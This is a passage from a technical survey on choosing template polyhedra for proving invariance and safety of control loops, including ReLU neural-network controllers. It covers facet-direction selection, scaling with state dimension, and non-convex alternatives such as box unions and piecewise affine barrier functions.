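Principal component analysis can find directions from simulation data without any linearisation. It subtracts the mean from the visited states and finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most and least, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. A box with its sides along these directions has only 2n facets. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* credits Stursberg and Krogh with this approach and warns that such boxes can be too conservative.

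The one-neuron loop shows how the loss arises. Near the equilibrium, let the disturbance be independent at each step and uniform between −ε and ε. A long simulation then gives principal directions close to (−0.23, 0.97) and (0.97, 0.23). For ε = 0.01, the smallest invariant sets compare as follows:

| Facet directions | Largest deviation of x₁ from equilibrium | Largest deviation of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
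| Axes | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Principal components | 0.052 | 0.074 |
| Jordan decomposition | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Rotating the box by about 13 degrees gives a far smaller invariant set, but its area is still 50 times that of the Jordan parallelotope. Principal components describe where the states lie but not where they go next, which invariance depends on. They are also always perpendicular, while the best directions here are at 45 degrees to each other. Still, principal components are a reasonable starting template for a loop with no useful linearisation. Bad samples can make the set larger or the test fail, but they can't make the test accept a set that isn't invariant.

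### Directions from failed proofs

A failed proof contains information about which direction is missing. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2017), in *Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra*, turned this into an algorithm for hybrid automata, which switch between modes that each have their own limits on the velocities. Their systems contain no neural networks. The algorithm starts with a small or empty template and repeats these steps:

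1. Compute template polyhedra for the reachable states, mode by mode. If none touches a bad mode, the system is safe.
2. Otherwise, take a sequence of modes along which the polyhedra reach a bad one, and check whether any real trajectory can follow it. If so, the system is unsafe.
3. If not, find a half-space for each mode in the sequence, such that each half-space contains everything reachable from the one before, and nothing reachable from the last one is bad.
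4. Add the outward normals of these half-spaces to the template and start again.

Solving one convex optimisation problem shows that no trajectory can follow the sequence of modes and gives the new facet directions. These directions exclude every false alarm along that sequence, however long the system stays in each mode.

The experiments compared an empty starting template with octagons, and with PHAVer, a tool that uses general polyhedra. On safe systems with linear constraints, the results were:

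| System | Directions found from an empty template | Time | Directions in the octagon template | Time with octagons | Time with PHAVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer's protocol, 4 processes | 440 | 34 s | 32,768 | 1,213 s | 135 s |
| Fischer's protocol, 5 processes | 2,335 | 860 s | about 256,000 | over 24 h | 78,807 s |
| Cruise control, 7 cars | 384 | 573 s | 12,544 | over 24 h | over 24 h |
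| Clock synchronisation, 17 components | 578 | 240 s | 27,774 | over 24 h | over 24 h |

The direction counts are totals over all modes. For the seven cars, the final successful pass took about four seconds, and failed attempts with incomplete templates took nearly all the remaining time. Knowing the right directions in advance would have cut the running time by more than 99 per cent. Octagons were often faster when the system was unsafe. For the unsafe version of the 17-component system, they took 109 seconds, while refinement from an empty template took more than 1,700. A real violation shows up in any template, but refinement had to deal with hundreds of false alarms first.

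The same idea finds the missing direction in the one-neuron loop. Suppose ε = 0.01, the loop starts at its equilibrium, and x₂ must stay below 0.8. Box analysis reports a false violation after about 60 steps, with the neuron on throughout. Working backwards from the bound on x₂ adds the direction x₁ + x₂, because x₂⁺ = 1 − ½(x₁ + x₂) + w stays below 0.8 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 0.42. No other direction is needed, because x₁⁺ + x₂⁺ = 1 + w is at least 0.99 whenever the neuron is on, so the new condition requires nothing of the step before.

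A ReLU loop becomes a chain of affine maps once we fix which neurons are on at each step, so a failed linear program provides the half-spaces. The number of on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons and steps, and a network with hundreds of neurons could produce very many false alarms. *Space Time Interpolants*, by Frehse, Giacobbe and Henzinger (2018), extends the approach to piecewise affine systems and checks whether the computed sets have stopped growing. These systems are closer to ReLU loops, but there seem to be no published tests on a neural controller.

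Program analysts have other ways to find directions. Monniaux points out that a template reveals the relation 2x = y only if someone has already supplied the direction 2x − y. He suggests first running an analysis with general polyhedra and keeping the facet directions that stop changing. Gronski and colleagues treat the directions as unknowns alongside the offsets and improve both by policy iteration, starting from a simple template. Their method found directions that proved the desired property on a set of benchmarks, though policy iteration can get stuck here too.

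### Directions that change from step to step

A method that computes reachable sets over a finite horizon can use a different template at each step. If y = Ax with A invertible, a facet c·x ≤ b of the current set becomes cA⁻¹·y ≤ b, so the natural new direction is cA⁻¹. Transforming every facet this way describes the image exactly. The rule for invariance is the reverse and adds cA, because c·y = cA·x, so bounding the image in a chosen direction c requires bounding the current set in direction cA.

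Entesari and Fazlyab push directions forwards through a ReLU network layer by layer:

1. For an affine layer with weight matrix W, replace the template C by CW†, where W† is the pseudoinverse. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, add directions perpendicular to the range of W, in which the output cannot vary.
2. For a ReLU layer, add the directions that express that every output is at least zero.
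3. After the last layer, discard one of any two directions whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.98.

Computing directions for Ax and for Bπ(x) separately and combining the two lists worked better than treating the whole loop as one network.

On a double integrator, Entesari and Fazlyab's adaptive method solved 74 maximisations in 10 seconds. Everett and colleagues' method, with four fixed directions per step, took 1.1 seconds with guided splitting of the initial set and 6 seconds with a uniform grid. On a quadrotor with six state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the adaptive method solved 426 maximisations over 12 steps in 214 seconds. Guided splitting took 19 seconds, and the uniform grid had not finished after 27 hours. Entesari and Fazlyab's earlier method took 2,170 seconds.

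In the double integrator plots, the adaptive sets look much tighter, especially at later steps, but Entesari and Fazlyab give no volumes. They also changed both the directions and the solver, so the plots do not isolate the effect of the directions. The quadrotor's starting box is at most 0.1 wide in any variable, much smaller than most useful invariant sets would be.

In continuous time, the directions can move smoothly. *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* follows one trajectory as the centre of the set and lets each facet direction α obey the adjoint equation

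α̇ = −αJ,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the centre. For a linear system without disturbance, α·(x − centre) then stays constant along every trajectory, so the offsets never need to change. For a nonlinear system, the choice cancels the first-order part of the motion, and only second-order terms and the disturbance move the offsets. These terms are small when the set is small.

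Harapanahalli and Coogan tested this on the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables, a repeating cycle and no neural controller. They started from a rectangle 0.25 wide and 0.0025 high that the cycle passes through, and followed it for slightly more than one turn of the cycle, which took under eight milliseconds to compute. When the set returned, it passed completely through the starting rectangle, which they take as verifying that the cycle is stable.

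If every trajectory that starts on the segment x₂ = 0 inside the starting rectangle crosses that segment again after one turn, the states visited along the way form an invariant set. A plot of the sets is good evidence that this happens, but a complete proof would require checking the crossing directly and accounting for errors in the numerical integration.

Moving directions suit a cycle better than an equilibrium, because near an equilibrium they gradually line up with the direction in which the state decays fastest. For the loop x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁, x₂⁺ = 0.3x₂, five steps turn the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) into multiples of (1, 243) and (1, −243). Both rows then bound almost only x₂, so they limit x₁ poorly when a disturbance keeps widening the set.

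### Comparing sets with different facets

The test Φ(b) ≤ b compares two offset vectors row by row, which makes sense only if both sets use the same rows. For example, a diamond whose four sides lie at distance 0.9 from the origin has smaller offsets than a box with half-width 1, but its corners lie on the axes at distance 1.27, outside the box.

The correct check for whether {x : Dx ≤ e} lies inside {x : Cx ≤ b} maximises each old row over the new set:

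max { c_i·x : Dx ≤ e } ≤ b_i for every i.

These are linear programs and do not involve the network, so they take little computation compared with the step itself. If the new set is not empty, Farkas' lemma gives an equivalent certificate, a non-negative matrix H with HD = C and He ≤ b.

If the new set contains every successor of the old set and lies inside the old set, both are invariant. In a longer chain S₀, S₁, …, S_k, each set contains all successors of the one before, and it may be that only the last set, S_k, lies inside S₀. The union of S₀ to S_{k−1} is then invariant, even if none of these sets is invariant alone. Each of them must avoid the bad states. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Periodic Operation* (2025) uses a related construction for machines that repeat a cycle, in which the sets map into one another and the method also designs the controller.

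Bacci and colleagues allow the last set to lie anywhere in the union of earlier ones. This makes success more likely but the check harder, because several polyhedra can together cover a set that none of them contains. Keeping the old facets and adding new ones avoids the check, since the new set then always lies inside the old one. The number of facets grows, so it helps to drop redundant ones.

### Templates with a fixed arrangement of corners

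Recent work on template selection in control mostly concerns configuration-constrained polytopes, which *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (2022) introduced. These fix the facet directions and also which facets meet at each corner. The corners then move linearly with the offsets. For example, take the shape

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ u, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ v, x₁ + x₂ ≤ c.

The slanted side has corners at (u, c − u) and (c − v, v) if u ≤ c, v ≤ c and c ≤ u + v. These conditions are linear inequalities in the offsets b, written in general as Eb ≤ 0. Each corner is V_j b for a fixed matrix V_j.

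For a linear machine whose controller is still free, we can give each corner its own command u_j. The polytope can be made invariant exactly when some b and some permitted commands satisfy

C(AV_j b + Bu_j) + d ≤ b for every corner j, and Eb ≤ 0,

where d holds the largest disturbance in each facet direction. All of this is linear in b and the commands, so a solver can optimise both together. The earlier certificate for linear loops contained the product Hb of two unknowns, which this formulation avoids.

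Fixing the arrangement need not exclude useful shapes. In *On Universal Minkowski Classes of Polytopes*, Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2026) prove that for any number of dimensions and any accuracy, some single arrangement can approximate every bounded, closed convex set to that accuracy, relative to the set's diameter. Their construction averages one polytope from each possible arrangement, which adds facets to the template. In the plane, the template needs no extra facets. In three dimensions, a cube with one extra slanted direction has seven facets and eight possible arrangements, and a template with ten facets covers them all. For the 12 facet directions of a dodecahedron, the construction gives 62.

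Houska and colleagues computed control invariant sets for a system with three state variables, using each of the eight seven-facet arrangements and then the ten-facet template. The ten-facet template gave the same set as the best of the eight, but with one optimisation instead of eight. The theorem also concerns only shape, and a polytope close to an invariant set may not be invariant. A lightly damped loop tolerates little approximation error, so it may still need many facets. They say that their construction can take a lot of computation in three or more dimensions, although each template is computed only once and can be reused for other systems of the same dimension.

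Badalamenti, Mulagaleti and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection*, instead choose directions for a particular system. They start from a simplex, the polytope with the fewest facets, and use nonlinear optimisation to find a linear transformation that lets some controller make the simplex invariant. Then they try cutting off each corner with a new facet, recompute the best invariant set for each cut, and keep the cut that brings the set closest to the corners of the permitted region. Each round adds one facet, and the result never gets worse, because the new facet can always be placed where it cuts nothing off.

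For a triple integrator with three state variables, they ran 20 rounds and chose the template from the tenth, which has 14 facets and 24 corners. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, no round of the procedure brought an improvement. They call this a local minimum. Cutting one corner at a time can't find improvements that require adding several facets at once. They used a transformed box instead, which has 20 facets and 1,024 corners.

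These methods do not directly certify a given neural controller. Checking the corners is enough only because the machine is linear and the commands can vary linearly between corners. With a ReLU network, the worst state can lie partway along an edge, as it did for the one-neuron loop on the square. The polytopes are still useful as candidate invariant sets for networks that imitate a predictive controller, and as safe sets for Chung and Kousik's correction layer. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Difference-of-Convex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives a similar convex condition for systems whose dynamics are a difference of two convex functions. Every ReLU network can be written this way, so the condition might extend to neural loops.

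## How do cost and conservatism grow with the number of state variables?

Most of the worked examples so far have one or two state variables, whereas a realistic drone model has ten or more. With more variables, templates need more facets, each facet takes longer to bound, and simple shapes fit the loop's behaviour less well.

### Counting facets

A box in n dimensions has 2n facets and an octagon has 2n². A richer template uses every nonzero direction whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ⁿ − 1 facets. We can measure how much the extra facets help by placing every facet at distance 1 from the origin, so that the polyhedron just contains the unit ball, and finding the distance from the origin to its farthest corner.

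| Template | Facets at n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 50 | Farthest corner at n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4 | 20 | 100 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 7.07 |
| Octagon | 8 | 200 | 5,000 | 1.08 | 2.24 | 5 |
| All entries −1, 0 or 1 | 8 | 59,048 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.41 |

When a box and an octagon are fitted tightly around the unit ball in n ≥ 3 dimensions, the box's farthest corners are √n from the center and the octagon's are √(n/2). The octagon has n times as many facets, but its farthest corners are closer by only a factor of √2.

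When a loop rotates the state, its smallest invariant set can be a ball, and a close polyhedral approximation of a ball needs exponentially many facets in the number of state variables n, whichever facet directions are chosen. *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) proves that a polytope that contains the unit ball and has no corner farther than d from the center needs at least e^(n/(2d²)) facets. In every direction θ, some facet must cut off the ray within distance d, so its unit normal c must satisfy c·θ ≥ 1/d. The directions that satisfy this for one facet form a cap covering at most e^(−n/(2d²)) of the sphere, and the caps must together cover the whole sphere. For d = 1.1, the bound is 63 facets at n = 10 and about 940 million at n = 50.

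Measuring error by volume, which tolerates a few distant corners, does not reduce the number of facets much. Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur (2026), in *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes*, measure the volume that belongs to only the ball or only the polytope, and prove that the number of facets needed is still exponential in n. By their formula, an error of 10 per cent takes at least about 620 facets at n = 10 and about 6 trillion at n = 50. Kur (2017), in *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes*, shows that the best error with N facets is of order N^(−2/(n−1)) once N is large enough, so halving the error at n = 50 takes roughly 24 million times as many facets.

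These bounds apply to round sets. If a loop has an invariant box, 2n facets are enough at any n.

Projections partly solve this problem. *The computational complexity of convex bodies* describes a construction by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski in which a polytope with a number of facets proportional to n·ln(1/ε) has a projection that approximates the ball to within a factor of 1 + ε. A projection works well as the input set of a maximisation, since the solver only needs some extra variables, but it works badly as the output set, because the invariance test compares offsets facet by facet and the projection's facets are not given explicitly.

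Lists of corners grow faster with dimension than lists of facets. A box in 50 dimensions has 100 facets and about 10¹⁵ corners. Approximation doesn't avoid this growth, because Gorodzha and colleagues prove that any polytope matching a cube's volume to a fixed relative error needs exponentially many vertices. An algorithm should therefore store only C and b and compute everything else by maximising over Cx ≤ b. Computing the exact image of a polyhedron is also impractical. According to *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, the standard elimination methods typically take doubly exponential time even for one affine layer.

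### The cost of one facet, and of one run

With k undecided neurons, a MILP solver has to explore 2ᵏ on–off patterns in the worst case. The number of state variables, n, affects this count through k. If a neuron has n input weights of size 1/√n and the state lies in a box of half-width r around the origin, the neuron's input ranges up to r√n on either side of its bias. As n grows, more neurons can therefore switch within the box, even if the network stays the same size. The gap between such a neuron's output and the line that bounds it from above also grows, up to about r√n/2.

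Bound propagation takes polynomial time. For a network with L hidden layers of N neurons, bounding all the neurons takes about ½L²N³ multiplications, because the method carries N rows back through every earlier layer. All facets share these bounds, so each one adds only about LN² multiplications. With two layers of 100 neurons and 200 facets, the total is about six million, which a laptop does in well under a second. Each slanted facet also needs one linear program.

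In practice, MILP times often grow much more slowly than in the worst case. Akinwande and colleagues trained controllers of three sizes for two of their benchmarks, each with four state variables. Going from 150 to 600 neurons raised the time for the actuated cart from 2 to 3 seconds. For the unicycle car, networks with 250, 500 and 1,000 neurons took 1,308, 1,165 and 2,952 seconds. However, the starting boxes were again very small.

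Suppose each tightening step multiplies the excess over the final offsets by 0.9. Reducing the excess to a tenth of its initial value then takes 22 steps for any n, and each step needs m maximisations. The table uses 3.5 seconds per MILP, the average for the original actuated-cart network, and a round figure of 0.01 seconds for bound propagation.

| State variables | Template | Facets m | Maximisations | With MILPs | With bound propagation |
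|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Box | 20 | 440 | 26 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 10 | Octagon | 200 | 4,400 | 4.3 hours | 44 seconds |
| 50 | Box | 100 | 2,200 | 2.1 hours | 22 seconds |
| 50 | Octagon | 5,000 | 110,000 | 4.5 days | 18 minutes |

The MILP times for 50 variables are optimistic because each program would probably take longer too. Finding each offset through ten yes-or-no checks would multiply all the times by ten. A loop that converges more slowly also needs more steps, about 229 if each step multiplies the excess by 0.99.

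Parallel hardware can speed up each step, but the steps must run in order because each one uses the offsets from the one before. With 5,000 processors, the 4.5 days would shrink to 77 seconds.

An invariance test only has to cover one tick of the loop. Akinwande and colleagues also encoded many ticks in a single program, for an aircraft model with six state variables. OVERTVerify took more than three hours for three ticks. Their own tool took less than three hours for 20 ticks, but its sets were several orders of magnitude larger in volume.

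### A stable loop that defeats boxes

A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. If H is one, then so is the matrix [H, H; H, −H], so starting from the single number 1 gives Hadamard matrices of size 2, 4, 8 and so on. The one of size 4 is

[1, 1, 1, 1; 1, −1, 1, −1; 1, 1, −1, −1; 1, −1, −1, 1].

Dividing H by √n gives an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths. The loop x⁺ = rQx therefore multiplies the distance from the origin by r at each step, so it is stable for every r below 1.

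Boxes become more conservative here as n grows. Every entry of |Q| is 1/√n, so |Q| multiplies the vector of ones by √n, and its spectral radius is √n. By the spectral test for linear loops, an invariant box exists only if r√n ≤ 1. In the cube of half-width 1, for example, the corner (1, 1, …, 1) is at distance √n from the centre, and Q moves it to (√n, 0, …, 0), outside the facet at distance 1.

| State variables | Largest r for a box | Facets of the box | Largest r for an octagon with equal offsets | Facets of the octagon |
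|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 32 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 32 | 0.5 | 512 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 128 | 0.25 | 8,192 |

The octagons in the table are the sets where |x_i| ≤ 1 and |x_i ± x_j| ≤ 1 for every pair of variables. The largest scaling they allow is twice that of boxes, but it still falls as 1/√n.

No orthogonal matrix is worse for boxes than this one, but such a loss is not unusual. For a large n × n matrix A with independent, normally distributed, mean-zero entries, the spectral radius of |A| is about 0.8√n times that of A.

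### Better coordinates, and when they don't exist

For the Hadamard loop, a change of coordinates removes the loss completely. The matrix Q is symmetric and orthogonal, so Q² = I. Q therefore leaves x + Qx unchanged and flips the sign of x − Qx. If we take n independent entries of these two vectors as coordinates, each step multiplies every coordinate by r or −r, so any box centred on the origin is invariant for all r ≤ 1. In the original coordinates, such a box is a parallelotope with 2n facets.

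For linear loops that rotate the state within planes, a 16-sided polygon in each plane takes 8n facets in total, or 400 at n = 50. The number of facets therefore only has to grow in proportion to n, as long as the matrix is diagonalisable and the loop isn't too lightly damped. The main difficulty is finding the coordinates that separate these planes.

A neural loop may have no such coordinates, because each pattern of active neurons has its own matrix. Even the one-neuron loop has this problem. When the neuron is on, the only left eigenvector is (1, 1), up to scaling. When it is off, the left eigenvectors are (0, 1) and (1, −1). The two pieces share no left eigenvector, and a larger network can have a very large number of pieces.

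Song and colleagues learn curved coordinates, which are more flexible. Their results for three kinds of system suggest what happens as the dimension rises. The table compares the median volume of the sets they found with the volume they asked for and with the volume of the smallest box around the set. The box volumes are rough because each is the product of the variables' median ranges.

| System | State variables | Share of the requested volume | Share of the surrounding box | Share an ellipsoid would fill |
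|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 73% | 51% | 79% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 39% | 3% | 31% |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 8% |

The aircraft's set spans at least half the requested range in five of the six variables, but it fills little of its surrounding box because it contains only certain combinations of values. An axis-aligned box inside such a set would be tiny. The three systems also differ in their physics and networks, so the number of variables may not explain the whole trend.

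### Splitting a large system into small ones

Large systems are often made of small parts that each interact with only a few others. Suppose every facet of the template bounds the variables of a single part. The polyhedron is then a product of small polyhedra, one per part. To test a facet, we maximise over only the states of that part and of the parts that influence it, each ranging over its own small polyhedron. Each maximisation therefore stays the same size however many parts there are.

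For example, take a chain in which each part has one variable:

x_i⁺ = ½x_i + γ(x_{i−1} + x_{i+1}) + w_i, with |w_i| ≤ d.

Equal intervals of half-width h are invariant if ½h + 2γh + d ≤ h. With γ = 0.1, this condition becomes h ≥ 3⅓d for a chain of any length. If each of N parts influenced every other part with the same strength, the condition would be ½h + 0.1(N − 1)h + d ≤ h, which no h satisfies when there are six or more parts.

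The 56-variable platoon in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* has this kind of structure. Away from the ends, vehicles at the same position in the repeating pattern of three have identical maximisation problems, so solving the problems for three of these vehicles would cover the rest. The experiment instead evaluated every face, in parallel on a graphics processor.

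Leaving out irrelevant variables saves time in a similar way. In the cruise-control benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues ran, each update formula involves only two or three of the six state variables. Including only the relevant formulas in each MILP cut the time from 186 to 12 seconds. The saving can be far larger for a nonlinear formula that their method encloses over a grid. With four cells per axis, the standard way of dividing cells into simplices produces 384 of them for a formula in three variables and 2.9 million for one in six.

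A product of small polyhedra can't represent a limit that links two parts of the system, such as a limit on the gap between two cars. Choosing the gap itself as a state variable can sometimes fix this.

Parallel hardware is less useful for methods that divide the whole state space into cells. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* describes its algorithms as naturally parallel and well suited to graphics processors. But a uniform grid with ten cells per axis has a million cells for six variables and ten billion for ten, so each extra variable cancels a tenfold increase in computing power.

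### Making extra facets cheaper in continuous time

In continuous time, a template with m facet pairs and n state variables needs interval refinement if m exceeds n. The refinement uses m − n independent equations. Any combination of these equations is also valid, but some give tighter ranges than others. Finding the tightest ranges requires solving 2m linear programs. Sampling combinations evenly in every direction would require exponentially many combinations.

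Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, try only a small part of this space:

1. Write each extra row of the template as a combination of the first n rows, which gives one equation per extra row.
2. For every pair of these equations, add s mixtures of the two, at evenly spaced angles.
3. Use each equation to compute a range for every variable in it, and keep the intersection of all the ranges.

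The cost grows as s·m²(m − n)², which is polynomial. Adding a row to the template provably never loosens the refined ranges of the existing rows. This property depends on how step 1 chooses the equations, since a standard numerical routine may change all the equations when a row is added.

For the Van der Pol oscillator with six extra rows, sampling took 0.027 seconds and the linear programs took 23.6 seconds, about 870 times as long. The final bound from sampling was 25 per cent larger, but still much tighter than the one the linear programs gave in 14 seconds with four extra rows.

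They then tested how the method scales and compared it with CORA, using a platoon of vehicles moving in two dimensions. Each vehicle has four state variables and six template rows.

| Vehicles | State variables | Template rows | Subspace sampling | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 0.03 s | 3.1 s |
| 6 | 24 | 36 | 2.0 s | 5.6 s |
| 9 | 36 | 54 | 10.3 s | 10.6 s |
| 12 | 48 | 72 | 35.0 s | 12.9 s |

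Both methods proved that the platoon avoids an obstacle, but intervals without refinement did not. Increasing the platoon from six vehicles to twelve multiplied the sampling time by 18, close to the factor of 16 that the complexity formula predicts. The platoon has no neural controller, and the proof covers only three units of time, so these results are evidence about how much computation refinement takes, not about invariance.

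Most of that computation was avoidable. In this platoon, each equation involves one vehicle's position and velocity along one axis, so no two equations share a variable. Mixing in an unrelated equation adds an interval that contains zero, which can only widen the result. For twelve vehicles, the 24 basic equations would have given the same ranges as the full set of 5,544. Gould and colleagues remark that the basic equations are often enough in practice. A natural improvement would be to mix only equations that share variables.

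### Loops that preserve order

A system is monotone if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Traffic density on a road often behaves this way. For a monotone loop, simulating one step from the top corner of a box with the largest disturbance gives every upper entry of the step map, and simulating one step from the bottom corner with the smallest disturbance gives every lower entry. These two simulations replace 2n maximisations and give exact results. If the loop is also linear, A has no negative entries, so |A| = A and boxes add no conservatism.

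Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use monotonicity to prove safety for very large systems. They replace the template with a barrier certificate, a function whose value separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. They train a monotone neural network as the certificate and check it at the corners of finitely many cells, using only a simulator. On population models, going from 2 variables to 100 raised the number of samples from 9 to 107 and the time from 5 to 10 seconds. Two methods that don't use monotonicity failed with three or more variables.

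The largest case, an oscillator network with 13,659 variables, took 787 seconds. A ribosome model with only 1,000 variables took 14,113 seconds, so the number of variables is not the main factor in running time.

Two requirements limit the method's use for neural feedback loops. Unsafe states must be those where some quantity is too high, so that every larger state is also unsafe. Any controller the method trains must also be monotone, meaning its command never falls as the state rises. This rules out the usual kind of feedback, which opposes a deviation more strongly as it grows.

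Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. That embedding may be too loose to prove anything, however. For the Hadamard loop, the standard embedding replaces the entries of Q with their absolute values, so its bounds grow without limit once r exceeds 1/√n. With 64 variables, this happens for every r between 0.125 and 1, although the loop itself is stable.

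### Published sizes

The table lists some of the largest polyhedral results and one small exact test. The tasks and hardware differ, so the results are not a ranking of methods.

| Work | What it computed | State variables | Facets | Neurons in the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karg and Lucia | Invariant polygon, controller fixed | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Song and colleagues | Invariant set with curved facets, controller fixed | 6 | 12 | 24 |
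| Akinwande and colleagues, cruise control | Boxes over 50 steps, controller fixed | 6 | 12 | 100 |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Invariant parallelotopes, controller fixed | 8 | 16 | 200 |
| Gould and colleagues | Polyhedra over a finite time, no network | 48 | 144 | none |
| *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* | Invariant polyhedron, controller trained to fit it | 56 | 168 | 96, shared by all vehicles |

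The largest result has 56 state variables, but its controller was trained to fit the polyhedron. For controllers that were already fixed, the largest system in the table with an invariant polyhedron has eight state variables.

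## What do other shapes of set gain when one convex polyhedron is not enough?

Extra facets can make a polyhedron fit a convex invariant set more closely, but they cannot give it a bend or a hole. Suppose a point robot moves in a square room 10 metres wide, with a square block 8 metres wide in the middle, leaving a 1-metre corridor around it. The controller drives the robot along the corridor to a dock halfway along the right-hand side. The robot takes the shorter way and stands still if both ways are equally long. It never hits a wall, so the whole corridor, with an area of 36 square metres, is invariant.

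A convex set that avoids the block must lie on one side of some straight line, with the block on the other. The largest such set is one side of the corridor, which has an area of 10 square metres. Every convex invariant set therefore leaves out at least 72 per cent of the safe starting positions, whatever its facet directions. If the robot patrols the corridor in endless laps, no convex set works, because an invariant set would have to contain a full lap, and any convex set that contains a full lap also contains the block.

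### Cutting obstacles out of a polytope

Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, check sets of this kind, a polytope with smaller polytopes (obstacles) cut out of it. The machine is linear and runs in continuous time, and the controller is a network with piecewise affine activations such as ReLU. Nagumo's condition extends easily to these sets because each obstacle only adds its own facets to check, and on these the velocity must not point into the obstacle.

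The network divides each facet into finitely many pieces on which the velocity is affine, so the worst velocity on each piece occurs at a corner. Checking these corners therefore finds the exact worst velocity on the facet. The corners must include points where neurons switch, because the worst point can lie partway along an edge, as it did for the one-neuron loop.

The algorithm finds the pieces by cutting the state space layer by layer along the neurons' switching planes, skipping regions that don't touch the boundary. Jouret and colleagues timed it on a mobile robot in a square with two obstacles. With two hidden layers, increasing the total number of neurons from 32 to 512 raised the number of regions from 125 to 1,835 and the time from 28 to 4,541 seconds. Depth made little difference, as a network with 256 neurons took 1,263 seconds with two layers and 1,185 with eight.

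The number of state variables matters far more. For wagons connected by springs and a network of only 16 neurons, the results were:

| State variables | Linear regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 6 s |
| 4 | 253 | 62 s |
| 6 | 1,937 | 384 s |
| 8 | 8,120 | 1,629 s |

These runs measure computing time, but they can't be successful proofs. The set given for them lets each wagon's position range from 0 to 1 and its speed be as large as its position. A wagon at position 1 and speed 1 is about to leave the set, whatever force the controller applies. The set is also convex, so the only non-convex tests had two state variables.

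The method checks a given set and does not search for one. It also relies on continuous time. In discrete time, a check would have to cover the whole corridor, not just its boundary.

### Unions of boxes

Two works build the set from small boxes instead of fixing its shape. In both, the network models the machine rather than the controller, and a set passes if every state in it has some permitted command that keeps the next state inside. The result therefore does not certify any particular neural controller. The same recursion would work for a given controller, and would be simpler without the search for a command, but neither work applies it that way.

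*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* divides the state space into cells of side d. If variable j has a range of width L_j, the number of cells is the product over all j of L_j/d, each rounded up. The algorithm starts from the safe cells and uses interval bounds and MILPs to decide which ones can return to the current set in one step. It drops the others and repeats until nothing changes, which must happen because there are finitely many cells. The paper tests the algorithm on keeping a car in its lane.

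*Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* replaces the MILPs with bound propagation, which also allows activations such as tanh. For each box, it works as follows:

1. Bound the next states from the whole box by functions that are affine in the command. For any one command, these bounds give a box that contains all the next states.
2. Find the commands at which a side of this bounding box lines up with an edge of some box in the union. Whether the bounding box fits inside the union can change only there.
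3. These commands form hyperplanes that cut the command range into finitely many regions. Test one command from each region.
4. Keep the box if some command works. Otherwise halve it and try again, and discard pieces that still fail at the chosen resolution.

The algorithm repeats this over all boxes until a full round changes nothing. A companion algorithm finds boxes from which every command leads out of the safe region or into a box it has already ruled out. No controller can keep the system safe once its state is in such a box. This also helps template searches, because no safe invariant polyhedron can contain any of these states.

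Both examples have two state variables. For lane keeping, with a model of 12 neurons, the computation took between 0.22 and 3.81 seconds. The other example is an agent drifting in a swirling flow, whose velocities come from a network with three layers of 256 neurons. This computation took 80 seconds at a resolution of 1,024 cells per axis, 245 seconds at 2,048 and 2,056 seconds at 4,096. The last doubling of the resolution multiplied the time by 8.4, although it only quadrupled the number of cells in a full grid. Splitting only the boxes that fail avoids building the full grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but the boundary of the set still needs very many small boxes.

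These guarantees also apply only to the network model. If the real machine differs slightly from it, a state near the edge of the set could leave, and the method does not yet allow for such errors.

### Piecewise affine barrier functions

Samanipour and Poonawala (2025), in *SEROAISE*, describe the set by the sign of a function h that is affine on each cell of a partition. The set is where h ≥ 0. Such a function is called a barrier function if it satisfies

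ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary h is zero, so it cannot decrease there and trajectories cannot leave.

The cells come from the linear regions of a ReLU network. Since h and the velocity are both affine on a cell, it is enough to impose the conditions at the cell's corners, and a linear program can then find the coefficients of h. If the linear program cannot satisfy all the essential conditions, the algorithm splits the cells where they fail and tries again.

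Unlike in tightening, the set grows from one iteration to the next. Where the velocity at a boundary point is strictly inward, there is room outside for a small simplex whose states all flow into the set, so a larger invariant set exists. The next linear program searches for an invariant set that contains everything found so far. Every completed iteration therefore gives an invariant set, as in tightening.

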